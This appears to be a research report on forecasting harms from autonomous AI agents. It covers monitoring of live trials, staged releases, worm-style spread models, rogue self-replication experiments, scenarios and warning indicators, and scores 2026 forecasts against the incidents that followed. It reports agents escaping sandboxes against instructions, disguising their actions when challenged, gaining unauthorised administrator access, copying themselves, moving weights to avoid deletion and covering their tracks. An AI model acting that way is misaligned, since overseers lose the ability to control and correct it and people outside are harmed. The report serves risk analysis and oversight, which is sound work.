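| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Influenced by people | 54.8% |

Li also traced six of the phenomena that had spread widely, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. The site's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

The percentages are less certain than the general conclusion. They cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of nearly 56,000 that posted or commented during the two weeks. Promotional language and similar features of the posts had no significant connection with timing. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, which suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

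Regular timing does not rule out human influence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose owner had asked for manifestos could post one every four hours without further help.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that the amount of posting and spam changed overnight when the site imposed new rules on agents, but the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not. Those habits therefore probably came from the models, and a forecaster should expect them to carry over to other sites more readily than the amount of spam.

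*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more and drifted further from their assigned personalities after receiving many upvotes. Social rewards may affect agents this way, but part of the change could also come from owners who noticed that a post was popular and asked for more.

People quickly exploited Moltbook, and that may be its most useful lesson for forecasting. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data before the site intervened. People also got around the checks meant to keep humans out and ran spam campaigns, some with hidden instructions for other agents. In the earlier simulated town with 25 agents, nobody had anything to gain by cheating.

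### Making a live trial defensible

Removing restrictions makes a live trial more informative, but also more likely to cause the harm it is meant to forecast. AISI could learn how a real maintainer would respond to an agent's malicious code only because it left the internet open, but this meant relying on the maintainer to refuse the code.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, two outside experts agreed that the main failure in AISI's experiment was inadequate monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

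AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. One change is that staff must now justify giving agents internet access, instead of allowing it by default. The agents in the July test had access so that they could download tools, and a connection limited to approved download sites might have been enough.

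AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, which the July test lacked. Third, it changed how it designs tests, including by checking that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. This removes one reason for the agent to break the rules, but others remain. AISI therefore says evaluators should assume that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and limit the possible damage in advance.

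The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, similarly recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and using passwords and access keys that expire quickly. It also warns testers not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

These precautions limit what a trial can measure. If a monitor blocks an agent's message to a maintainer, the researchers learn that the agent tried to send it, but not how the maintainer would have replied. They can still count how many runs include a first attempt to break the rules, which is a good measure of propensity. The agent's behavior after a block is harder to interpret, because without the monitor it would have been in a different situation. These limits are acceptable for most purposes, since researchers can study people's responses separately and with their consent.

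Consent is a problem even in trials that cause no serious damage. Willison objected in May 2026 to experiments that "steal time from people", such as the one in which Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes. Willison wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. An agent under that rule is no longer autonomous in the sense used here, so the trial would show what it proposes to do, and only approved actions would reach anyone.

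Asking people for consent just before a trial would make them more suspicious than usual. Researchers could instead recruit shopkeepers and software maintainers who agree that an agent may contact them at some point in the next six months. These volunteers would probably still be more alert than other people, so the trial might underestimate how often an agent could deceive someone. But they would have consented, unlike the people who received the Village's emails.

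### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also treat a release as a series of trials, giving the model to a small group first and expanding access only if the results are acceptable. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Each stage then needs a forecast only for the next one. If *n* independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

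$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The developer should then be prepared for up to about six failures if the next stage has 2,000 sessions, or about 30 if it has 10,000. The upper limit on the rate falls as sessions without a failure accumulate, but if every stage is ten times larger than the last, the possible number of failures stays at about 30 per stage. Smaller increases in stage size reduce that number but make the trial take longer.

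Jones and colleagues suggest using their method during a release, which would suit limited live trials well. The developer could track how close the worst queries come to causing a failure, and pause the release before one does. Each stage would also supply new queries, so the forecast would depend less on whether the old ones were still typical.

However, approved partners may use a model very differently from the public. A security company that could lose its contract has little reason to run scams, so a first stage without incidents would be weak evidence of what people with more reason to run them would do. Some failures also take longer to discover than a stage lasts. If Anthropic had expanded access every month, it could have gone through six more stages before noticing its January incident.

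Other harms may appear only when many agents are running. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500, so opportunities for agents to influence one another grow much faster than the number of agents. At OpenAI, one agent's request for help led to a message board with about 1,200 participants. A trial with ten agents might not have produced a board, and even if it had, ten agents could not have mounted an attack of the same size.

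Staged release also depends on being able to undo a release. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Nor can it recall private data that an agent has made public. For harms that can't be undone, the developer needs a convincing forecast before the first stage, when it has the least evidence.

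AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

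## Can threat models and scenarios say how far the harm would spread?

Before the first stage of a release, a developer has little data about a model's failures, but it can still try to use an account of what causes a harm to calculate how far the harm would spread. Security researchers made such calculations for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without a person's help.

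### When the calculation worked

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected most of the web servers that were vulnerable to it in less than a day. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled its growth with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a)$$

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is the time in hours, and *K* is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. The factor 1 − *a* is the share still uninfected. It is close to 1 at first, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially. Once the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, half of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected, so each copy spreads at half its original rate.

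Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / *K* hours. Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at 1.8 for Code Red, which gives a doubling time of about 23 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, so estimates can differ noticeably even after the event.

Staniford and colleagues fitted a curve to a worm that had already spread, which is not a forecast, but they also simulated a much faster worm. It infected nearly all of the 300,000 vulnerable machines in the simulation in about 15 minutes. In January 2003, a real worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it within 10 minutes. Three of the researchers who measured Slammer's spread had made the earlier forecast, but they measured it using traffic records from several separate networks.

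The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected at least 75,000 machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds. The logistic equation, which accounts for the shortage of uninfected machines near the end, gives about 165 seconds to reach 90% of them. The real worm took longer because its traffic overloaded the networks it was using. Miscounting the vulnerable machines would have mattered much less than ignoring this congestion, since doubling their number adds only 8.5 seconds to the equation's estimate.

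The equation forecasts how a worm will spread but not what harm it will do. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, yet Moore and colleagues report cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections, all of which they call unforeseen. The calculation also did not give a date for the attack or a probability that anyone would launch one.

It worked as well as it did because a worm is unusually simple to model. Its program fixes its behaviour, so every copy acts the same way. Researchers can count the machines that have a particular flaw and watch network traffic to measure how often infected machines contact others. Slammer also spread too fast for people to interfere. Administrators began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine had the worm.

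### Why an agent is harder to model

An autonomous agent can change its behaviour when it meets resistance. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that when someone questioned the malicious code in AISI's July test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A rate measured before the challenge would not have described the agent's behaviour afterwards. The set of possible targets is also not fixed, because an agent that fails to get into one kind of machine can try another or ask a person to let it in.

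A worm can run on almost any machine it infects, but a capable language model needs expensive chips. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used one or two data-centre chips for each copy of the models they tested. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that today's agents usually depend on computing power that a person provides, and that this would change if an agent could earn money and reliably turn it into computing power. Agents have so far done poorly at earning money. Luna's San Francisco shop, for example, took in about as much in five months as it spent on Claude, before rent.

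Slower growth also gives people time to respond. A simple way to include this is to subtract the copies that defenders remove, together with those that run out of money:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a) - r a$$

where *r* is the share of copies lost per unit of time. While copies are still rare, their number grows at a rate of *K* − *r*. Suppose an agent starts with 10 copies and each makes a new one every ten days, so that *K* is 0.1 per day. The table shows how many copies there would be after 180 days, with invented removal rates.

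| Copies removed per day | Expected copies after 180 days |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 81,000 |
| 8% | About 370 |
| 12% | Fewer than one |

A forecaster who could not tell 5% from 12% would not know whether to expect a catastrophe or nothing. *r* was practically zero for Slammer during the ten minutes that mattered. Nobody has measured *r* for an agent, and it would probably rise once defenders learned what to look for. *K* could also change as the agent learned from its failures.

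Data from Code Red suggest how researchers might estimate a response. When the worm became active again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at only 0.7 and inferred that people had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines in the intervening 11 days. They could make this estimate only after the first outbreak.

### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR set out a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI systems copy themselves and operate outside human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) outlines how such a system would earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles such as new security measures. An agent running inside a company would first have to obtain its own weights, a step that an agent that already had an open-weight model could skip.

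The main worry is that switching off one server would no longer be enough to stop the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also argues that copies that earn more or hide better would gradually replace the rest through natural selection. This is plausible if copies differ in ways that they pass on. Selection would have little effect on copies with the same weights and instructions, although their saved notes could differ.

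AI companies now give autonomous replication less weight in their release decisions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed it among the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from its capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. Over the same period, models became much better at the skills that autonomous replication requires.

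AISI tracks those skills with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 kinds of task such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a bank's identity checks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but worse at installing themselves and keeping their access.

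These scores can make replication look closer than it is. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but they used pass@10, which counts a success if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. AISI also tested the tasks separately, so a model never had to deal with mistakes it had made in earlier tasks. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to.

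Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several of the steps together. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese open-weight model, copied itself in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and a smaller Qwen model did so in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 7%. The 19% rate is the better starting point for forecasting what an unrestricted model would do.

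In one demonstration, one copy of a language model set up another, which set up a third, across rented machines in four countries. The process took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. However, the researchers had provided the machines, fitted them with suitable chips and arranged for each copy to find its next target, and nobody was trying to stop the copying. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether an agent could pay for computing or find usable machines by itself.

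This helps explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* and *Signals in the Noise*, both from June 2026, still describe fully autonomous replication on the internet as out of reach. They rely on AISI's 2025 results, which are old for this field, but Air and colleagues did not test the whole sequence either. The table sets out the evidence on each step.

| Step | Evidence | What remains untested |
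|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Anyone can download an open-weight model. | Whether an agent could take a closed model's weights from a company guarding against it |
| Obtain money and computing | Models did well on simplified tasks in 2025 but struggled with identity checks. | Whether an agent could cover its costs for months |
| Install a working copy | Open-weight models managed it in up to 33% of runs on weak servers. | Well-defended servers that the agent must find itself |
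| Keep the copies running | This was among the weaker areas in AISI's 2025 tests. | Persistence while defenders search for the copies |
| Adapt to a response | An agent changed tactics in AISI's July test, but a maintainer still refused its code. | A response by many organisations at once |

The findings above concern capability, but AISI also reported on propensity. In the same 2025 tests, it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have made such attempts when other researchers gave them a reason to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. *Signals in the Noise* cites another in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. These results are compatible with AISI's, since a model may have no general tendency to spread but still do so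 when it seems useful for a task.

METR has also used its threat model to make a dated forecast. It judged rogue replication very unlikely for OpenAI models developed in the six months to April 2026, if progress stayed on trend. METR had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes half the time it tried. A deliberately aggressive projection for April raised that task length to 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication, partly because agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests, and partly because rogue copies would face fraud investigators and the police.

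That reasoning is clearer than most because it includes a number and a date for reconsidering it. But the 20-hour figure is based on judgement, and METR had been making such projections for only about eight months. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication. The forecast has now expired, and it is not evidence that later models fall below the threshold.

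### What happens when analysts multiply the steps

A natural way to turn such a table into a forecast is to estimate a probability for each step and multiply:

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times P(4 \mid 1,2,3) \times P(5 \mid 1,2,3,4)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. An analyst who gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.8 gets a total of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. One who gives each step 0.6 gets about 0.08. The first total is about four times the second, though the two analysts might consider the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 modest. If they split the same story into ten steps and kept the same estimates for each step, the totals would be about 0.11 and 0.006, a ratio of about 18.

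The second comparison also shows how the number of steps can affect the estimate. Splitting a step in two should not make the outcome less likely, because each part should have a higher probability than the original step. But a cautious analyst may still assign 0.7 or 0.8 to each part, and a long list of conditions can then make almost any outcome look improbable.

People also tend to forget that the probability of each step should assume the agent has passed the earlier ones. Suppose there are five steps, and the agent is equally likely to be a strong one, which passes each step with probability 0.95, or a weak one, with probability 0.25. An analyst who considers each step separately will estimate 0.6 for each, and so 0.08 for passing all five. But an agent that has passed the first step is probably a strong one, so its chance of passing the second is about 0.80. The correct probability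 of passing all five is 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵, or 0.39. In this invented example, ignoring the dependence makes the forecast about five times too low.

Success at an early step can also make a later one harder, because an agent that earns a lot of money or makes many copies of itself is more likely to attract attention. An analyst has to consider how each pair of steps is related, and there is little evidence about this.

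Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against three kinds of target in sequence. It succeeded in 19% of runs against the first, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The later runs started from saved copies of earlier successes, so each rate is conditional on reaching that point. Multiplying the three rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of three successes in a row.

That figure is for a single attempt at each target. With ten independent attempts at each, the chances rise to 88%, 61% and 46%, and the probability of the whole chain rises to about 25%. A real defender might notice the failed attempts, which would lower it again. The probability therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the agent gets, which depends on its surroundings as much as on the model.

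Measured probabilities also go out of date. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of the Qwen model in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81%. An analyst who applied the older figure to the newer model, nine months later, would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than 13.

A single chain also describes only one route to the harm. An agent that cannot pass an identity check might persuade a person to open the account, and one that cannot earn money might steal computing instead. If three independent routes each had an 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Some routes also avoid most of the chain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so they did not need to earn money or copy their weights. Air and colleagues discuss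 people who release self-replicating agents on purpose. Such people could supply the computing themselves.

For these reasons the total is less useful than the estimates that go into it. Two analysts who arrive at 0.33 and 0.08 can compare their estimates for each step, find, for example, that they disagree mainly about identity checks, and then test that step. Even a reliable total would give only the chance that an agent establishes itself. How far it would then spread depends on growth and removal rates, which the chain does not include.

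### How authors build scenarios

A written scenario can include things a chain leaves out, such as rivals copying one another or a government changing its mind. Two well-known examples were completed in April 2025. AI 2027 follows one detailed timeline before offering alternative endings, while the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, described five different futures.

The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises to write AI 2027 and had hundreds of people review the text. Another group, FutureSearch, supplied separate forecasts of when particular AI capabilities would arrive and how much companies would earn. The AI 2027 team offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited people who disagreed to bet against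 it.

AI 2027 describes April 2027 as the last point in its scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then, an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. After that, governments begin to consider extreme measures, and the story depends on decisions that nobody can forecast well. Much of what a reader would want to know about uncontrolled AI falls in this later part.

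CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that did not follow from the others. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether a powerful model's weights are publicly available. CFG treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into types of future.

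Their judgement had a large effect on which combinations remained. For example, they ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China with no AI that speeds up research, which removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

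CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", and its method supports this. It chose the five futures partly for their usefulness, so a reader cannot infer that an event is probable because it happens in three of them. The nine questions are also too coarse to forecast what one agent would do. An agent could ruin a dozen companies without changing any of the answers. Misuse, for example, counts as large-scale only if it kills more than a million people, causes over $100 billion in damage or shifts an election result by more than 3%.

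### Detail and probability

A story with more details is less likely to come true in full, because each added detail could turn out wrong. Twenty independent details, each 90% likely, have a 12% chance of all being right. Yet people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a plain one.

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment they had run at a forecasting conference the year before. They asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The combination cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every case in which both events happen includes a suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47%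 with the invasion and 0.14% without it. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

AI 2027 could have this effect on readers, who may become more confident in the outcome because they can picture how it happens. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and AI 2027 credits him with "the fun parts". But a long text also gives sceptics more to object to, and the experiment used one-sentence events, so it does not show how much a long scenario shifts a reader's estimate.

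Detail is still useful, because a scenario that gives dates and quantities can be proved wrong, while a vague forecast that AI will cause serious trouble is almost impossible to check. Writing out the steps can also expose a contradiction that a summary would leave out. Readers can get these benefits without the bias if they estimate the probability of the main outcome before reading the story, then ask which details gave them a reason to change their estimate.

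AI 2027 made detailed predictions for 2025, which its authors graded in early 2026. They estimated that quantitative measures of progress had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. That is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers had considered far too fast, but they were grading their own predictions, and qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously.

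The period was also the easiest part to forecast, because it covered only the first nine months after publication. The pace measured over 2025 is weak evidence about 2026, because the rate of progress could have changed. Even if the scenario is right about the speed of AI progress, the grading provides almost no evidence about the later claims on which its warning depends, including whether an AI would deceive its developers and what governments would do about it.

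Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the project says "held up well". This is some evidence of skill, although people remember successful scenarios more readily than failed ones, as they do with exercises. A fair test would grade all the AI scenarios published in 2021 by the same rules.

### Naming the warning signs in advance

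Scenarios can also help people who do not trust them as predictions. If several loss-of-control scenarios share the same early events, an organisation can list those events and watch for them. Intelligence agencies call this method "indications and warning", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted it to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology.

They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would in theory suggest a loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has happened. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and drift in behaviour. The evidence determines a warning level.

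| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

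The advantage is that people can agree on a response before they are under pressure. A company could decide to suspend a certain kind of deployment if Level 3 evidence appears, and would then have to explain itself if it carried on. It can make this rule without settling whether the overall risk is 5% or 50%.

The levels need more precise definitions to be applied consistently. "Widespread" might mean ten incidents to one reader and ten thousand to another. A count can also rise just because more people use agents. Fifty incidents in ten million deployments is the same rate as five in a million, but it looks more like a pattern. The level could be too low if companies fail to notice or disclose incidents, and an agent that conceals its actions well would leave fewer incidents to find.

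The order of the levels also contains a forecast. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect trouble to build up gradually, and a step-by-step scale is most useful if it does. If a new model went from isolated incidents to large-scale harm within a week, the intermediate warnings would come too late to act on.

A sign is informative only if it is more common when serious harm is on the way than when it is not. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious loss of control within some period. It believes that a certain sign would appear in 60% of the cases that lead there and in 10% of those that do not. If the sign appears, the probability becomes

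$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = 0.24$$

or 24%. If the sign would appear in 60% of cases either way, seeing it should not change the estimate at all. The figures here are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend, but even rough answers would show which signs are worth monitoring.

By this standard, the seven indicators are too broad to give much further warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that researchers or users have already observed all of them in some form, so another example of a model deceiving someone would add little. Analysts could draw narrower signs from the steps of the rogue replication threat model, such as an agent passing a bank's identity check without human help, paying for its own computing for a month, or keeping a copy running for a week on a machine whose owner is looking for it. They could estimate the probability of each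 now and revise their estimates for the later steps as soon as one occurred.

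## Did any of these methods foresee the events of 2026?

METR came closest to foreseeing these events. In May 2026, two months before agents broke into Hugging Face, it concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small operations of their own, though not yet ones that would be hard to stop. Other researchers, forecasters and exercise organisers had given more general warnings. In the statements compared here, no one predicted what the agents would try to achieve or how closely they would work together.

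### Statements made before July

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR considered whether agents had the means and motive to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. Part of the evidence came from a red-teaming exercise in which, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, someone had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

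In *Security Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimated the chance that an AI would succeed if it tried to take partial control of its developer's computers. For the leading American company's best internal model, the estimates were below 1% for December 2025, 1% for December 2026 and 80% for December 2027.

Others gave opinions without numbers. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (February 2026), researcher William Marcellino predicted "a massive cybersecurity incident" that year and linked it to businesses' growing use of agents. The Stack reported that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference on 1 July that models might try to take over their machines in an "overzealous" attempt to help. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute's exercises in April and June 2025 showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind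 what models could do.

Groups of forecasters also gave probabilities. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about AI-enabled attacks by states. On the prediction market Manifold, a handful of people bet on *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, a question about accidents caused by a company's own agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The survey closed on 10 June.

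| Source and date | Method | Statement | What happened | Specific enough to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | Scenario with probabilities | 1% chance of partial control in December 2026, if an AI tries | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Yes, but the definition is unclear |
| IST, April and June 2025 | Tabletop exercises | Monitoring lags well behind capability | OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July activity and AISI took three | Barely, since it sets no size for the lag |
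| Smith and colleagues, October 2025 | Tabletop exercise | Rogue agents attack infrastructure worldwide in late 2025 or early 2026 and kill 26 people | No such attack | Yes, but RAND did not offer it as a forecast |
| RAND, February 2026 | Expert opinion | A "massive" cybersecurity incident in 2026 | Agents broke into several organisations | No, since "massive" has no definition |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Prediction market | 21% chance that a major company's own agent seriously damages it in 2026 | Agents disrupted OpenAI's research systems | Yes, though "serious" needs a judge |
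| METR, May 2026 | Model tests, company information and red-teaming | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust | Agents organised themselves for days, and OpenAI stopped them after noticing | Partly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Survey | 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 (median expert) | Still open | Yes, but perhaps not until 2050 |
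| RAND Forecasting Initiative, before July 2026 | Crowd forecast | 4% chance of a qualifying state attack before 1 July | It did not happen | Yes |
| Bhardwaj, 1 July 2026 | Engineer's threat model | Agents may try to take over their machines in order to help | They did, and reached the internet through a package store | No, since it gives no date or rate |

### Guarding against hindsight

Marcellino's prediction would have come true in many years. Suppose such a prediction comes true 95% of the time when the forecaster has real insight, and 80% of the time when the forecaster has none, because serious incidents are common. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of forecaster equally likely should then raise the probability of insight from 50% to only 54% when the prediction comes true.

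METR's statement was less likely to come true by luck, because it specified agents inside AI companies, where much of the July activity took place. However, METR wrote "plausibly", so the statement could still have been right if no agent had misbehaved all year. The claim that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust was easier to disprove, since agents that survived a determined search would have contradicted it. The July case also fits METR's definition only loosely, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they existed, but did not know what they were doing.

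People seldom collect failed predictions. RAND's series of exercises included a scenario in which China used Americans' grievances about AI to stir up unrest, and nobody counts that as a failed forecast. It would therefore be inconsistent to count Robot Insurgency as a success because some agents later carried out an attack. The wording of IST's statement dates from August 2026, so it may be clearer than what the organisers concluded in 2025, although one participant said at the time that there was no plan.

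The incidents are also too closely related to serve as separate tests, so a forecast that fits the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI has probably passed closer to one test than three. All three cases arose from capture-the-flag exercises with some filters off, and Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each involved in two of them.

### A one per cent chance

Whether Dean's forecast failed depends on which of the two definitions of partial control in *Security Forecast* a reader uses. In the summary, an AI has partial control if it can run unmonitored work while people are "unwitting" or unable to regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. A later passage leaves out "unwitting". By 19 July, agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and the company's alarm went off only that day. That might count as partial control under the summary's definition, but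 probably not under the later one, because OpenAI regained control.

If the 1% is the chance that this would happen at all by the end of 2026, its Brier score is 0.98 if July counts and 0.0001 if it does not. Dean also does not say whether the figure applies to a single attempt. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

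The forecast may also have assumed better security than OpenAI had. It drew on a poll of about ten people at an AI security workshop about a data centre built to withstand leading intelligence agencies. On average, they thought an AI would need to be able to complete hacking tasks that take a top team of five about a year. OpenAI's research environment was an easier target. Many of its agents shared one login for the package store, and on-call staff allowed a suspicious run to continue. So even a perfect forecast of the models' hacking skill could have led to the wrong probability.

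### What the public questions left out

Most of the public questions concerned deaths or very large losses. In January 2025, 135 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a combined estimate of 75% for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Six months later, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* stood at 34% for a similar event by the end of 2026. The experts in the June survey put the chance of an event reaching 50 deaths or $100 billion at 62% by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by that year.

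None of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI or Google is known to have come near any of these thresholds, so someone who followed only these questions would have seen nothing change in July. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0016 for its 4% forecast, but its question excluded attacks by non-state actors and data breaches that did not disrupt operations, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted even if it had happened a month earlier.

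The Manifold question about a company's own agents was more relevant. OpenAI is large enough to qualify, its agents took down its package store, and the company says responding to the attack caused significant costs and delayed its research. But the market had so few traders that the 21% is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

A better question would have asked whether an agent under test would gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Even that would have been hard to score, because the public may not know about an incident when the question closes. Claude broke into an outside organisation's systems in April 2026 and Gemini did so in May, but neither model's developer had told the public by 1 July. If the question had closed that day, the answer on public evidence would have been no. Predicting incidents therefore partly means predicting disclosures, and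 forecasters should ask for a separate probability for each.

### Capability and propensity

Several people foresaw the kinds of capabilities involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to cover their tracks. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". People underestimated the extent of these capabilities, especially how much the agents could achieve by pooling their work.

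OpenAI's experience shows how extrapolating from earlier models can fail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer internal model, built to work for very long periods, was told to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. More tests of the earlier models would only have made a forecaster more confident that the new one would stop too.

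OpenAI found this through limited, monitored use by its own staff, after its existing tests had missed it. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that looks at a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. So a limited live trial revealed the tendency behind the July attack. OpenAI first described the trial publicly on 20 July, but it had restored access several weeks earlier, so it knew of the tendency before the attack began.

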